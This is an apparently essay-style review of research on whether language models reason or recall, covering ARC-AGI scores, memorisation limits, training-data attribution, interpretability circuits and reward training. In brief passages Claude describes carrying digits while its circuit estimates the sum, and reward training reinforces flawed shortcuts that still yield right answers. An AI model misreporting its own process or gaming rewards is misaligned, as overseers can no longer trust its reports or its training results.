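By this definition, a system scores highly if it can handle situations very different from those it has met, after little practice and with little knowledge supplied in advance. Stored answers therefore show no intelligence, however many there are. Pattern recognition can still count as intelligence if the patterns are abstract enough to carry over to new tasks.

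Chollet's test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent. In December 2024 a version of OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5 per cent, using an enormous amount of computation.

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute then asked whether models solve such puzzles in the intended way. They used a related set of puzzles, each built around a simple concept such as "above" or "inside", and asked models to state the rule they had used. If the intended rule is to remove the top object, but that object is also the smaller one in every example, "remove the smaller object" produces the same grids. Some models matched people's accuracy, but their stated rules captured the intended idea less often than people's did. Quanta Magazine reports that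 the models did well on a carefully designed test through "surface-level 'shortcuts.'" However, the rule a model states may not be the one it used.

Programs took about a year and a half to score highly on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles from 2025. The best entry in that year's competition, which required programs to run offline on hidden puzzles, scored 24 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85 per cent in 2026 and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent. A network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard. A network that small cannot have acquired broad knowledge of the world, so part of its skill must come from practice on puzzles of this type. Scores on the test may therefore partly measure practice, which Chollet's formula counts against a system.

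### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games that come without rules or a stated goal. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and has to try the available actions to discover what they do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. The score compares how many actions a model needs on each level with how many people need when they first see the game. A model scores 100 per cent if it does at least as well as those people on every level.

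The best model at launch scored 0.51 per cent. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* identifies three common problems in the models' reasoning. The models saw what an action changed but did not turn this into a general rule. They mistook the new game for one they already knew. When they finished a level, they often learned nothing from it that would help on the next. These errors fit the limiting reading very closely.

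They did not last. These are the later scores on hidden games:

| 2026 | Model | Keeping only its own notes | Keeping its earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The two columns of scores differ in the harness, the software that shows the model each screen and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The alternative harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long.

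The harness behind the near-perfect result supplies no information about the games. It stops the model from losing its earlier reasoning, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore goes too far in crediting the software for the result. The gap in scores does show how misleading a low score can be. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning.

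Models from before Astra could do still better with more help. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This raised the score to 99 per cent without changing the models' weights. The figure isn't comparable with those in the table, because the games were the public ones and, when Opus did poorly on a game, the system replayed it with Fable and kept the better score. The result still suggests that much of what the models lacked in the spring was a way of organising their work.

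Astra did something similar without being given that structure. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote down how each game worked as logical rules, invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play, and used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He said the key question is how robust the ability is, and complained that little is known about how the system works.

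His argument about what intelligence needs gains support, but the claim that language models cannot supply it is weakened unless OpenAI turns out to have added a separate symbolic component. Writing rules for an unfamiliar game and planning with them is also close to what Shea means by content-independent computation, at least in the text the model writes.

This doesn't settle whether Astra is intelligent in Chollet's sense, because the score measures actions within a game, while his formula also includes what a system learned beforehand. OpenAI has not said how much practice Astra had on similar games. ARC Prize is planning a fourth test for early 2027, which Faisal says will measure the ability to create new ideas.

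### What disappeared and what remained

The failures that looked most like fixed limits have nearly disappeared. Changing the names and numbers in questions already made almost no difference to GPT-4o, and unfamiliar games went from nearly impossible for models to nearly solved within nine months. The games in the final test were hidden, and the models had to discover the rules while playing. Someone could still say that the models had just learned more patterns, but calling this pattern recognition no longer implies a limit on what they can do.

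The tendency to give a familiar answer to a changed question has been more persistent. GPT-4 showed it in decoding tasks in 2024, and far more capable models showed it on riddles and practical questions in 2026. The graded form of the account correctly predicted both the drop in performance and the kind of mistake. It is less certain how far this holds for the latest models, because the riddle and paired-question studies both predate GPT-6 Astra. In a single run by Opper AI, GPT-5.5 recommended walking to the car wash, while Claude Opus 4.8 recommended driving.

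The two trends are compatible if models have both general procedures and strong habits, like the small network that could follow long chains of assignments but still used its first-line shortcut. An unfamiliar game has no stock answer to interfere, and the model has many moves in which to detect a mistake. A riddle about two fathers and two sons strongly evokes a stock answer, and the models had to respond immediately. On this view, a model can do better on a new, difficult problem than on an easy question that closely resembles a famous one.

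## Stored text and learned procedures inside trained models

Test scores give only indirect evidence of whether a model relies on stored answers or general procedures. Researchers can get more direct evidence by measuring how much a network can store, tracing its answers to training documents, and altering its internal numbers to see which computations it depends on.

### How much a model can store

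Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training small transformers on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn from a set of 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits of information and a string carried 704. Because random strings have no pattern to learn, a trained network that can encode one in fewer than 704 bits must have memorized at least part of it.

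As the researchers added strings, the total saving rose and then levelled off. For a network with 6.86 million weights, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 complete strings. The limit was about 3.6 bits per weight across network sizes. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Developers have trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves one bit of storage for every 520 tokens. Even with good compression, at 2 bits per token, the text would take up about 1,000 times the model's capacity.

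Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per weight, based on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 for another family of small transformers, in a similar test with random labels. The figure depends on the network and the method, but a lower one widens the gap between how much the model can store and how much text it was trained on.

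Still, at 2 bits per token, 3.6 gigabytes would hold 14 billion tokens, or roughly 100,000 books. A model therefore cannot be a table of everything it has read, but it might have stored any particular riddle or test question. A large model would also have room for every sum of two four-digit numbers, which would take about 300 million weights, but storing every sum of two six-digit numbers would take nearly 5 trillion. A model that reliably adds six-digit numbers must be using a method that takes fewer weights, though that method could be a set of rules of thumb.

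Ordinary text is harder to study than random strings because a network can predict much of it without having seen it. Morris and colleagues compared each network with a larger reference model trained on more text. If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a passage and the network needs only 30, they count the other 70 as memory of that passage. Networks memorised individual passages up to a capacity limit. When the training text exceeded that limit, they memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting new ones.

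A possible reason, which the researchers mention, is that a full network has to save space by sharing information between passages. Weight decay similarly favoured a compact method in the small arithmetic networks. But the shared information need not be a procedure, since storing a common phrase or the capital of France only once also saves space.

The researchers also gave networks the start of a passage and checked whether they completed it word for word. Once the training set was large enough, the networks completed unseen passages as often as passages from the training set, so an exact match does not prove that a network memorized the passage. However, the researchers had carefully removed duplicates from the training set, so this result may not apply to text such as a famous riddle, which may appear on the web thousands of times.

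### Tracing an answer to training documents

The obvious way to find out whether a document contributed to an answer is to train the model again without it. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions:

1. They work out how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of the answer.
2. They work out how the document would push each weight during training.
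3. They estimate where the weights would settle if the document counted slightly more, given the pull of all the other training text.
4. They multiply the estimated change in each weight by its effect on the answer, and add up the results.

The influence of document x is −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ), where θ stands for the weights, f is the logarithm of the answer's probability, and L is the loss on the document. H describes how the total loss curves as the weights change, and is used for the correction in step 3. A document has a high score if training on it would move the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

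Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They scored 5 million documents from the models' pretraining text, each 512 tokens long, for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. A typical factual question was about the height of the tallest mountain. For the reasoning questions, the models did short calculations such as (7 − 4) × 7, found the slope of a line between two points, or solved simple equations, and wrote out their steps.

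The researchers then searched for the answer in the 500 most influential documents for each question:

| | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-weight model | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35-billion-weight model | 30% | 0% |

The sample did contain some of the reasoning answers. For 13 of the 20 short sums, the researchers found documents that contained the answer to one of the steps but ranked outside the top 500. The documents that ranked highly often explained the method. For all 20 slope questions put to the larger model, the top 100 documents included a formula or code for calculating a slope.

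A document that influenced the model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to the others, even though the questions used different numbers. To check whether this happened just because the questions looked alike, the researchers repeated the analysis with questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared.

In the larger model, the influence of training documents was slightly more concentrated for reasoning questions than for factual ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a fact comes from a few specific documents. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, though they also consider that the result may be noise.

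The study covered only a small part of the training text, so it may have missed more influential documents. Ruis and colleagues think a model is unlikely to depend on such rare documents for simple subtraction and multiplication. Their calculation also held the attention layers fixed and ignored post-training. They do not claim that models never retrieve answers to reasoning questions.

Even if the tracing is accurate, it shows which documents a network learned from without showing what it learned. Pages of worked sums could teach a network to carry digits, or just that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. In either case the network would draw on documents about arithmetic without needing one that contained the particular answer. The findings are therefore strong evidence that the network doesn't retrieve whole answers to these questions, but much weaker evidence against the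 process Kambhampati describes, in which it recombines small remembered pieces.

Later studies have tested the role of training text by changing it. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained first on rule-governed data with no real-world meaning and then on language, code or mathematics. The early training improved what the models learned afterwards, so at least some of what a network learns from procedures carries over to very different material. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces circuits inside a network, rather than the network's answers, to training examples. Changing the data confirmed that particular examples affect whether a circuit forms.

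Tracing is harder for modern chatbots, which go through several training stages with different data and goals. According to *DebugLM* (2026), influence estimates become unstable under such training.

### Circuits for copying and arithmetic

To find out what a model has learned, researchers look for circuits, which are groups of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. The best-understood circuit continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a story introduces a character called Velk Orun and later mentions "Velk". An attention head, one of the units that move information between tokens, has already marked "Orun" as the token that came after "Velk". When "Velk" reappears, a head in a later layer uses that mark to locate "Orun" and makes it the likely next word.

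Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described these copying heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) and found them in models of many sizes. The heads copy random tokens as well as names, so the step is content-independent in Shea's sense. It is also a clear case of pattern matching, since the heads find what followed the current token earlier in the text and repeat it. A procedure can therefore be both general and a form of pattern matching. This circuit matches patterns in the text it is given and needs no stored example of the pair it copies.

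Arithmetic in a single forward pass looks less tidy. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. The researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of the network out of features, which are patterns of internal activity that each stand for something recognisable, such as "a number ending in 6". They traced which features affected which others, then tested these findings by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model.

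Researchers found two main paths inside Claude when it added 36 and 59. One combines rough sizes and estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised link from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "the sum ends in 5". Only one number near 92 ends in 5, so the answer is 95. When they asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described adding the columns and carrying the one.

Claude's circuit for addition is very similar to rules of thumb that can get every two-digit sum right and still fail on longer numbers. It estimates the tens instead of carrying into them.

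The memorised link is tied to particular digits, but it is more flexible than a line in a table of sums because it can work in many different settings. The same features were active when Claude had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. That requires adding 36 to 1959, although the text doesn't present this as a sum.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues reached a similar view of several open models, including Llama 3, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found individual units that each respond to a simple property of a calculation, such as a result between 150 and 180, and make the matching answers more likely. Each unit only narrows the range of likely answers, but many units together usually pick out the correct one. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", which differs from both a memorised table and a general algorithm.

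Describing units one at a time can make a method look more piecemeal than it is. In the small network that added numbers on circles, a unit examined alone might have looked like a rule about remainders, but it was part of a uniform calculation. The evidence for a patchwork goes beyond single units, though, because the tests on Claude also separated the estimate from the last digit.

### Circuits for planning, counting and deduction

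The Anthropic researchers tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, which writes one token at a time, plans the end of a line before starting it. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it". Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote that line's first word.

Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made Claude write a line that ended in "habit" instead. When the researchers inserted a feature for "green", Claude wrote a sensible line that led up to "green", which doesn't rhyme. So the planned word shaped the words before it, although the researchers had expected Claude to improvise until the last word. The result rules out the idea that next-token prediction produces only short-sighted models, but the plan was only for a single word.

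To predict a line break in text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to estimate the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and judge whether the next word will fit. Because it receives tokens rather than letters, it must also have learned how long each token is.

Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku judges whether the next word will fit on a line. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve in its internal space, somewhat like a mark on a bent ruler. It represents the line width on another curve. Certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that they line up when the count is close to the limit. Several heads do this at slightly different distances from the end of the line, and together they estimate the remaining space more precisely than any one could.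 The model then compares that space with the length of the likely next word.

The method works whatever the text is about, but familiar associations can interfere with it. Inserting "@@", which has a special use in records of changes to computer code, made some attention heads attend to the wrong place and disrupted the count.

This kind of interference is a bigger problem in deduction. Kim, Valentino and Freitas studied it in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2025), mainly in GPT-2, a small, old model. They gave it arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", which should continue with "C". The circuit they found suppresses B, the term that appears in both premises, and passes C to the output. It works for arbitrary letters, but with real words, other attention heads add what the model has learned about the world, which can override the circuit when a valid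 conclusion is false or unfamiliar.

A circuit can also be content-independent without being logically sound. If it only suppressed the repeated term, it would also conclude from "Some A are B. Some B are C" that some A are C, which does not follow. Some dogs are pets and some pets are cats, but no dogs are cats. Kim and colleagues found that their circuit explained only the forms of argument on which the model already did fairly well.

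Shea's distinction sorts the parts of these circuits as follows:

| Task | Content-specific part | Content-independent part | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Little or none | Finding the earlier token and copying what followed | Content-independent |
| Adding two numbers at once | Links between last digits, and rough sums for ranges of numbers | Combining an estimate with a last digit | Mixed, mostly content-specific |
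| Breaking a line | The length of each token | Counting characters and comparing totals | Mixed, mostly content-independent |
| Planning a rhyme | Which words rhyme and suit the subject | Writing towards whatever word is planned | Mixed |
| Completing a syllogism | Knowledge of the world, which may interfere | Suppressing the repeated term and passing on the other | Mixed |

The claim that models work mainly by content-specific steps fits mental arithmetic well but line breaking poorly. It predicts arithmetic answers with the right size and last digit but a wrong digit in between, much like GPT-3's answers to multiplication problems. It would not lead us to expect that a model could count characters in lines of text it had never seen.

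### Words and their places

Most of these tasks depend on how things are arranged as well as which things are present. If a network represented a sentence only by adding up the numbers for its words, it would represent "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" identically. Older AI programs avoided this problem by storing symbols in labelled places. Researchers have long disputed whether a neural network can do something equivalent without having such places built in.

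McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested one proposal for how it could. Each word has a list of numbers f and each position, or role, has another list r. Multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other produces a grid, f ⊗ r. The network adds up the grids for all the words, and then stretches and shifts the result:

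W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

Suppose "cats" is (1, 0), "dogs" is (0, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, the grid for "cats chase dogs" has a 1 in the top left and bottom right, and the grid for "dogs chase cats" has a 1 in the other two corners. Adding just the two word vectors gives (1, 1) for both sentences.

The researchers fitted this equation to the internal numbers of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They then replaced the model's numbers for the varying part of each question with those from the equation, at every layer. The model did almost as well as before on all six tasks, which included short calculations, syllogisms, running computer code and turning active sentences into passive ones. The largest drop, in arithmetic, was 2.36 percentage points. The model did worse with a version of the equation that recorded which words were present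 but not their roles.

They also made targeted edits. When the model processed a sentence about a spy who helped a clever poet, they could subtract "clever" as a description of the object and add it back as a description of the subject. The model then responded as if the spy, rather than the poet, were clever. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended new answer 90.3 per cent of the time on average.

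This could still be a table with a separate entry for "cats as subject", another for "cats as object", and so on. McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving some combinations of word and role out of the data used to fit the equation. The equation still predicted how the model represented those combinations clearly better than chance on every task except arithmetic. Systematic combination of words and roles would explain this result, but a table of separate entries would not. Arithmetic is also where the circuits look most like a patchwork, which may explain the exception, though one negative result could have other causes.

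This is the best evidence so far that trained language models contain something like the structures critics said they lacked. However, it concerns only how the model represents a question. The equation replaced that representation, but the model still produced the answer through computation that remains unexplained. The researchers also had to propose the possible roles themselves, which is feasible for artificial sentences and short sums but much harder for ordinary conversation.

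A systematic representation also does not guarantee systematic behaviour. In earlier experiments, networks trained on sentences in which "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop well-organised representations only for combinations in its training data. Their test does not rule this out, because they withheld combinations from the equation but not from GPT-OSS.

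They conclude that neural networks are only approximately symbolic. In a separate experiment, they trained a decoder to reconstruct complicated sentences from the numbers that GPT-OSS stored at the full stop. The decoder reconstructed 71 per cent of the sentences exactly from the model's own numbers, and 96 per cent from the equation's cleaner version of them. The model's numbers seem to contain the structure with something else mixed in, which might be noise or might help a model handle the parts of language that don't follow neat rules.

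### How much of a model researchers can explain

These circuits are a small and unrepresentative sample. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The published cases are successes, and even their explanations cover only part of what the network did. We therefore can't estimate what share of a model's work is general by counting the general circuits in the literature. Such a count could overstate or understate the share, because a neat procedure is easier to recognise than thousands of overlapping rules but harder to recognise than a single recalled fact.

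Two leading research teams no longer make complete explanations their main goal. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate unwanted behaviour and to catch problems that a model's written reasoning may not reveal. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

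Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a set of internal numbers in words and another to recover the numbers from the description. A description that allows good recovery must carry information about the original numbers. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, and a description such as "the model is adding two numbers" would not show whether the model carries digits or estimates the sum. These tools may be very useful for noticing what a model's internal activity is about, but of little help in deciding how general its procedures are.

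There is also some reason to hope for fuller explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units. He had earlier started a project at OpenAI that could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of units. With better tools and a modern open model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the unit responses he examined have one main job, and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He presents this as a working hypothesis. One of his units responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages. Knowing what the unit detects is useful, but it could still belong to either a store of facts or a general procedure. Which one depends on how the unit works with thousands of others.

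The circuits described in the most detail also come from older models. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, and much stronger models may do mental arithmetic differently. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. More of its reasoning can therefore be studied only with these methods, and nobody has yet published a comparable account of how it adds two numbers.

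## Whether training by reward adds abilities that text prediction did not supply

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards it for getting them right, even if nobody has written the solution down. The model is then no longer only fitting human text, so arguments about the limits of doing so may not apply to it. But it learns from its own attempts, and text prediction shaped the network that produces them. Researchers disagree about whether reward adds abilities or only selects among those the model already had.

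### One round of training

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a typical set-up. Each round uses 128 mathematics problems with known answers. The model writes eight attempts at each problem, choosing tokens at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ. A program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely, and the next round starts from the adjusted model.

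A common method scores each attempt against the others at the same problem:

score = (r − r̄) / σ,

where r is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the average reward of the group and σ is the standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update raises or lowers the probability of every token in an attempt according to that one score. Nobody marks the individual steps, so a bad step in a lucky attempt gains probability along with the good ones.

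If all eight attempts at a problem fail, they all score zero, and the reward gives the model nothing to learn from, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A model with a 1 in 100 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all eight times in 92 per cent of groups. With a one in a million chance, it would need about 125,000 groups of eight, on average, to produce one success.

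### What a model can reach in many attempts

To find out what a model could already do before this training, researchers let it try each problem many times. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model (the model before reward training) has p = 0.01 on every problem. After training, p is 0.9 on 80 per cent of the problems and 0 on the rest.

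| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 72% |
| 16 | 15% | 80% |
| 160 | 80% | 80% |
| 256 | 92% | 80% |

The trained model is the better choice for getting a single answer. But the base model can solve more of the problems over repeated attempts, and training has left the model unable to solve a fifth of them.

Yue and colleagues found this crossing in real models when they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which had up to 32 billion weights, to versions that other groups had trained by reward. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 per cent ahead at 128 attempts. When Yue and colleagues trained a model by reward themselves,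 the share of training problems it solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell.

The researchers also found that the trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own more likely solutions. They concluded that reward training had made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had not added new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

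The predictability test covered only two problems, and because it averages over all the tokens in a solution, it can miss a single unlikely token that the solution depends on. If the base model gives one such token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million, that token raises perplexity, the usual measure, by only about 1.4 per cent. The crossing is stronger evidence because it depends on whether the base model actually reached correct answers.

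### Right answers from bad reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can also reach the correct answer by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer about 64 per cent of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reward. The base model caught up under ordinary scoring, but under the stricter scoring the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on the 2025 questions, which appeared after the base model was trained and so could not have been in its training data.

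The result did not hold on every test. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because its training problems all had whole-number answers while Minerva includes a lot of physics. There was little difference on two easier tests. Another language model judged the reasoning and could have made mistakes, although it checked each solution several times and the researchers reviewed some of its hardest cases.

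To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME 2024 questions it had answered. They found at least one valid solution for five of the six clear cases. They also found the crossing in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and guessing rarely works. Luck therefore explains part of the base models' success in mathematics, but not the whole pattern.

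Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the answer should improve the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to a right answer 90 per cent of the time and unsound reasoning 20 per cent, sound attempts will score above average, and training will make them more common. This depends on the gap between the two rates. If a flawed shortcut usually gives the right answer, training will strengthen the shortcut. After 180 steps of their training run, the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly, but many of those right answers still came with flawed reasoning.

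### Training for longer

ProRL, a paper on much longer reward training, suggests that earlier experiments may have stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. Reward training often penalizes the model for moving away from a fixed copy of the starting model. ProRL's recipe periodically replaces that copy with a more recent one, so the model can keep changing. The paper reports that after prolonged training, the model solved some problems that the starting model could not solve even in many attempts.

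Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested ProRL's released models on about 3,400 questions, mostly with thousands of attempts at each. Four of them had also worked on ProRL. They compared the second version with its starting model:

| Solved at least once by | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
| Only the ProRL model | 48 |
| Only the starting model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

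After the longer training, the model solved some questions it had not solved before, but it failed on more than three times as many that it had previously solved. Some of these gains and losses are probably due to chance, since a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may solve it in one test and not in another.

Most of the benefit was greater reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, the ProRL model succeeded at the first attempt 96 per cent of the time and the starting model 12 per cent, but both reached 100 per cent within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, however, an earlier ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

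The starting model was a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it had already learned from the solutions of a model trained by reward. The comparison shows what further reward training added, which is probably less than it would add to a model that had only been pretrained.

### Building new skills from old ones

Invented tasks can make it clearer what a model knew before it was trained by reward. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model a set of operations on strings of letters. They then rewarded it for correct results on problems that applied one operation to the output of another. The model learned to handle combinations it had never seen, including combinations of more than two operations. The skill of combining also carried over to a different task whose basic steps the model knew. Next-token training on the same data did not produce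 these abilities. In a post on the work, Yuan and colleagues add that the training problems had to require combining operations, and that rewarding the separate operations was not enough.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a less encouraging result. They used a small Qwen model and arithmetic modulo 11 with the numbers renamed, so that 7 might be called "e10". Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations to apply. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Before reward training, the researchers showed the model worked solutions that went forwards through the operations, backwards through them, or a mixture. They then tested it on longer problems:

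| Method shown beforehand | Accuracy before reward | Accuracy after reward |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could use both methods quickly learned to match each one to the problems it suited. A model that could use only one method never learned the other, though the backwards-only model became far better at the problems that suit working backwards. When the researchers tried to teach the model to chain several problems together, reward helped only if the model had already been trained on some two-part examples. They acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan's result.

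Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how often the starting model could already solve the problems used for reward. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then rewarded them on different sets of problems. They checked every step as well as the answer. On problems of the lengths covered in pretraining, reward raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. Rewarding the models on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on longer problems by as much as 42 per cent. The models also transferred what they had learned to problems about an unfamiliar subject if that subject had made up 1 per cent of pretraining, but not if it had made up 0.1 per cent.

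Reward training is much harder when a model starts with almost no successes. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes models that had to apply four string operations in a row. Reward training alone left their success rate below 3 per cent. Some worked examples of combinations raised it to between 40 and 48 per cent, and reward training then raised it to between 50 and 61 per cent.

Success also depends on the kind of combination. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models rewarded on two separate mathematical skills usually failed when a problem needed both. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models rewarded for writing programs that simulate moving objects improved from near zero to between 60 and 70 per cent accuracy on some new combinations, perhaps because pieces of code are easy to join. In both studies, accuracy was near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively new approach.

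### A procedure the model had not seen

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, provide the best evidence that training by reward can add new abilities. They trained a transformer from scratch on sequences of letters that change by fixed rules. One rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a". To shorten "bae", the model would write "bc" and then "a". The pretraining data contained only single steps like these, strung together in random order.

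The researchers then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, working one step at a time used too many tokens. With 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. After reward training, it solved some of them within 16 attempts. It had built up a collection of shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" directly, and reused them on new problems.

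The researchers also trained another copy to imitate only its own successful attempts, which worked less well. That copy improved faster at first but then stalled. It also tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid because it copied every step of a successful attempt, including the bad ones. Comparing successes with failures on the same problem had helped the other model avoid bad steps.

A larger experiment made memorised shortcuts less likely. The researchers taught the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B to simplify logical expressions one operation at a time, again with too little space for the harder problems. After reward training, it was tested on four difficulty levels with 40 problems each, and solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts per problem. Before reward training, it rarely solved any of these problems even in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a shortcut that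 training had neither demonstrated nor required. It simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, which is valid because "Y xor Y" is always false. It did this correctly in 7 of 9 cases with different expressions for X and Y.

This result counts against Kambhampati's view that more training usually fails to teach a model the procedure itself, but the experiment was small and the models had limited space. With more space, the starting models might have solved many of the hard problems one step at a time. Training by reward taught them a shorter procedure, which is a new skill, but it may not have let them solve a kind of problem they couldn't solve before.

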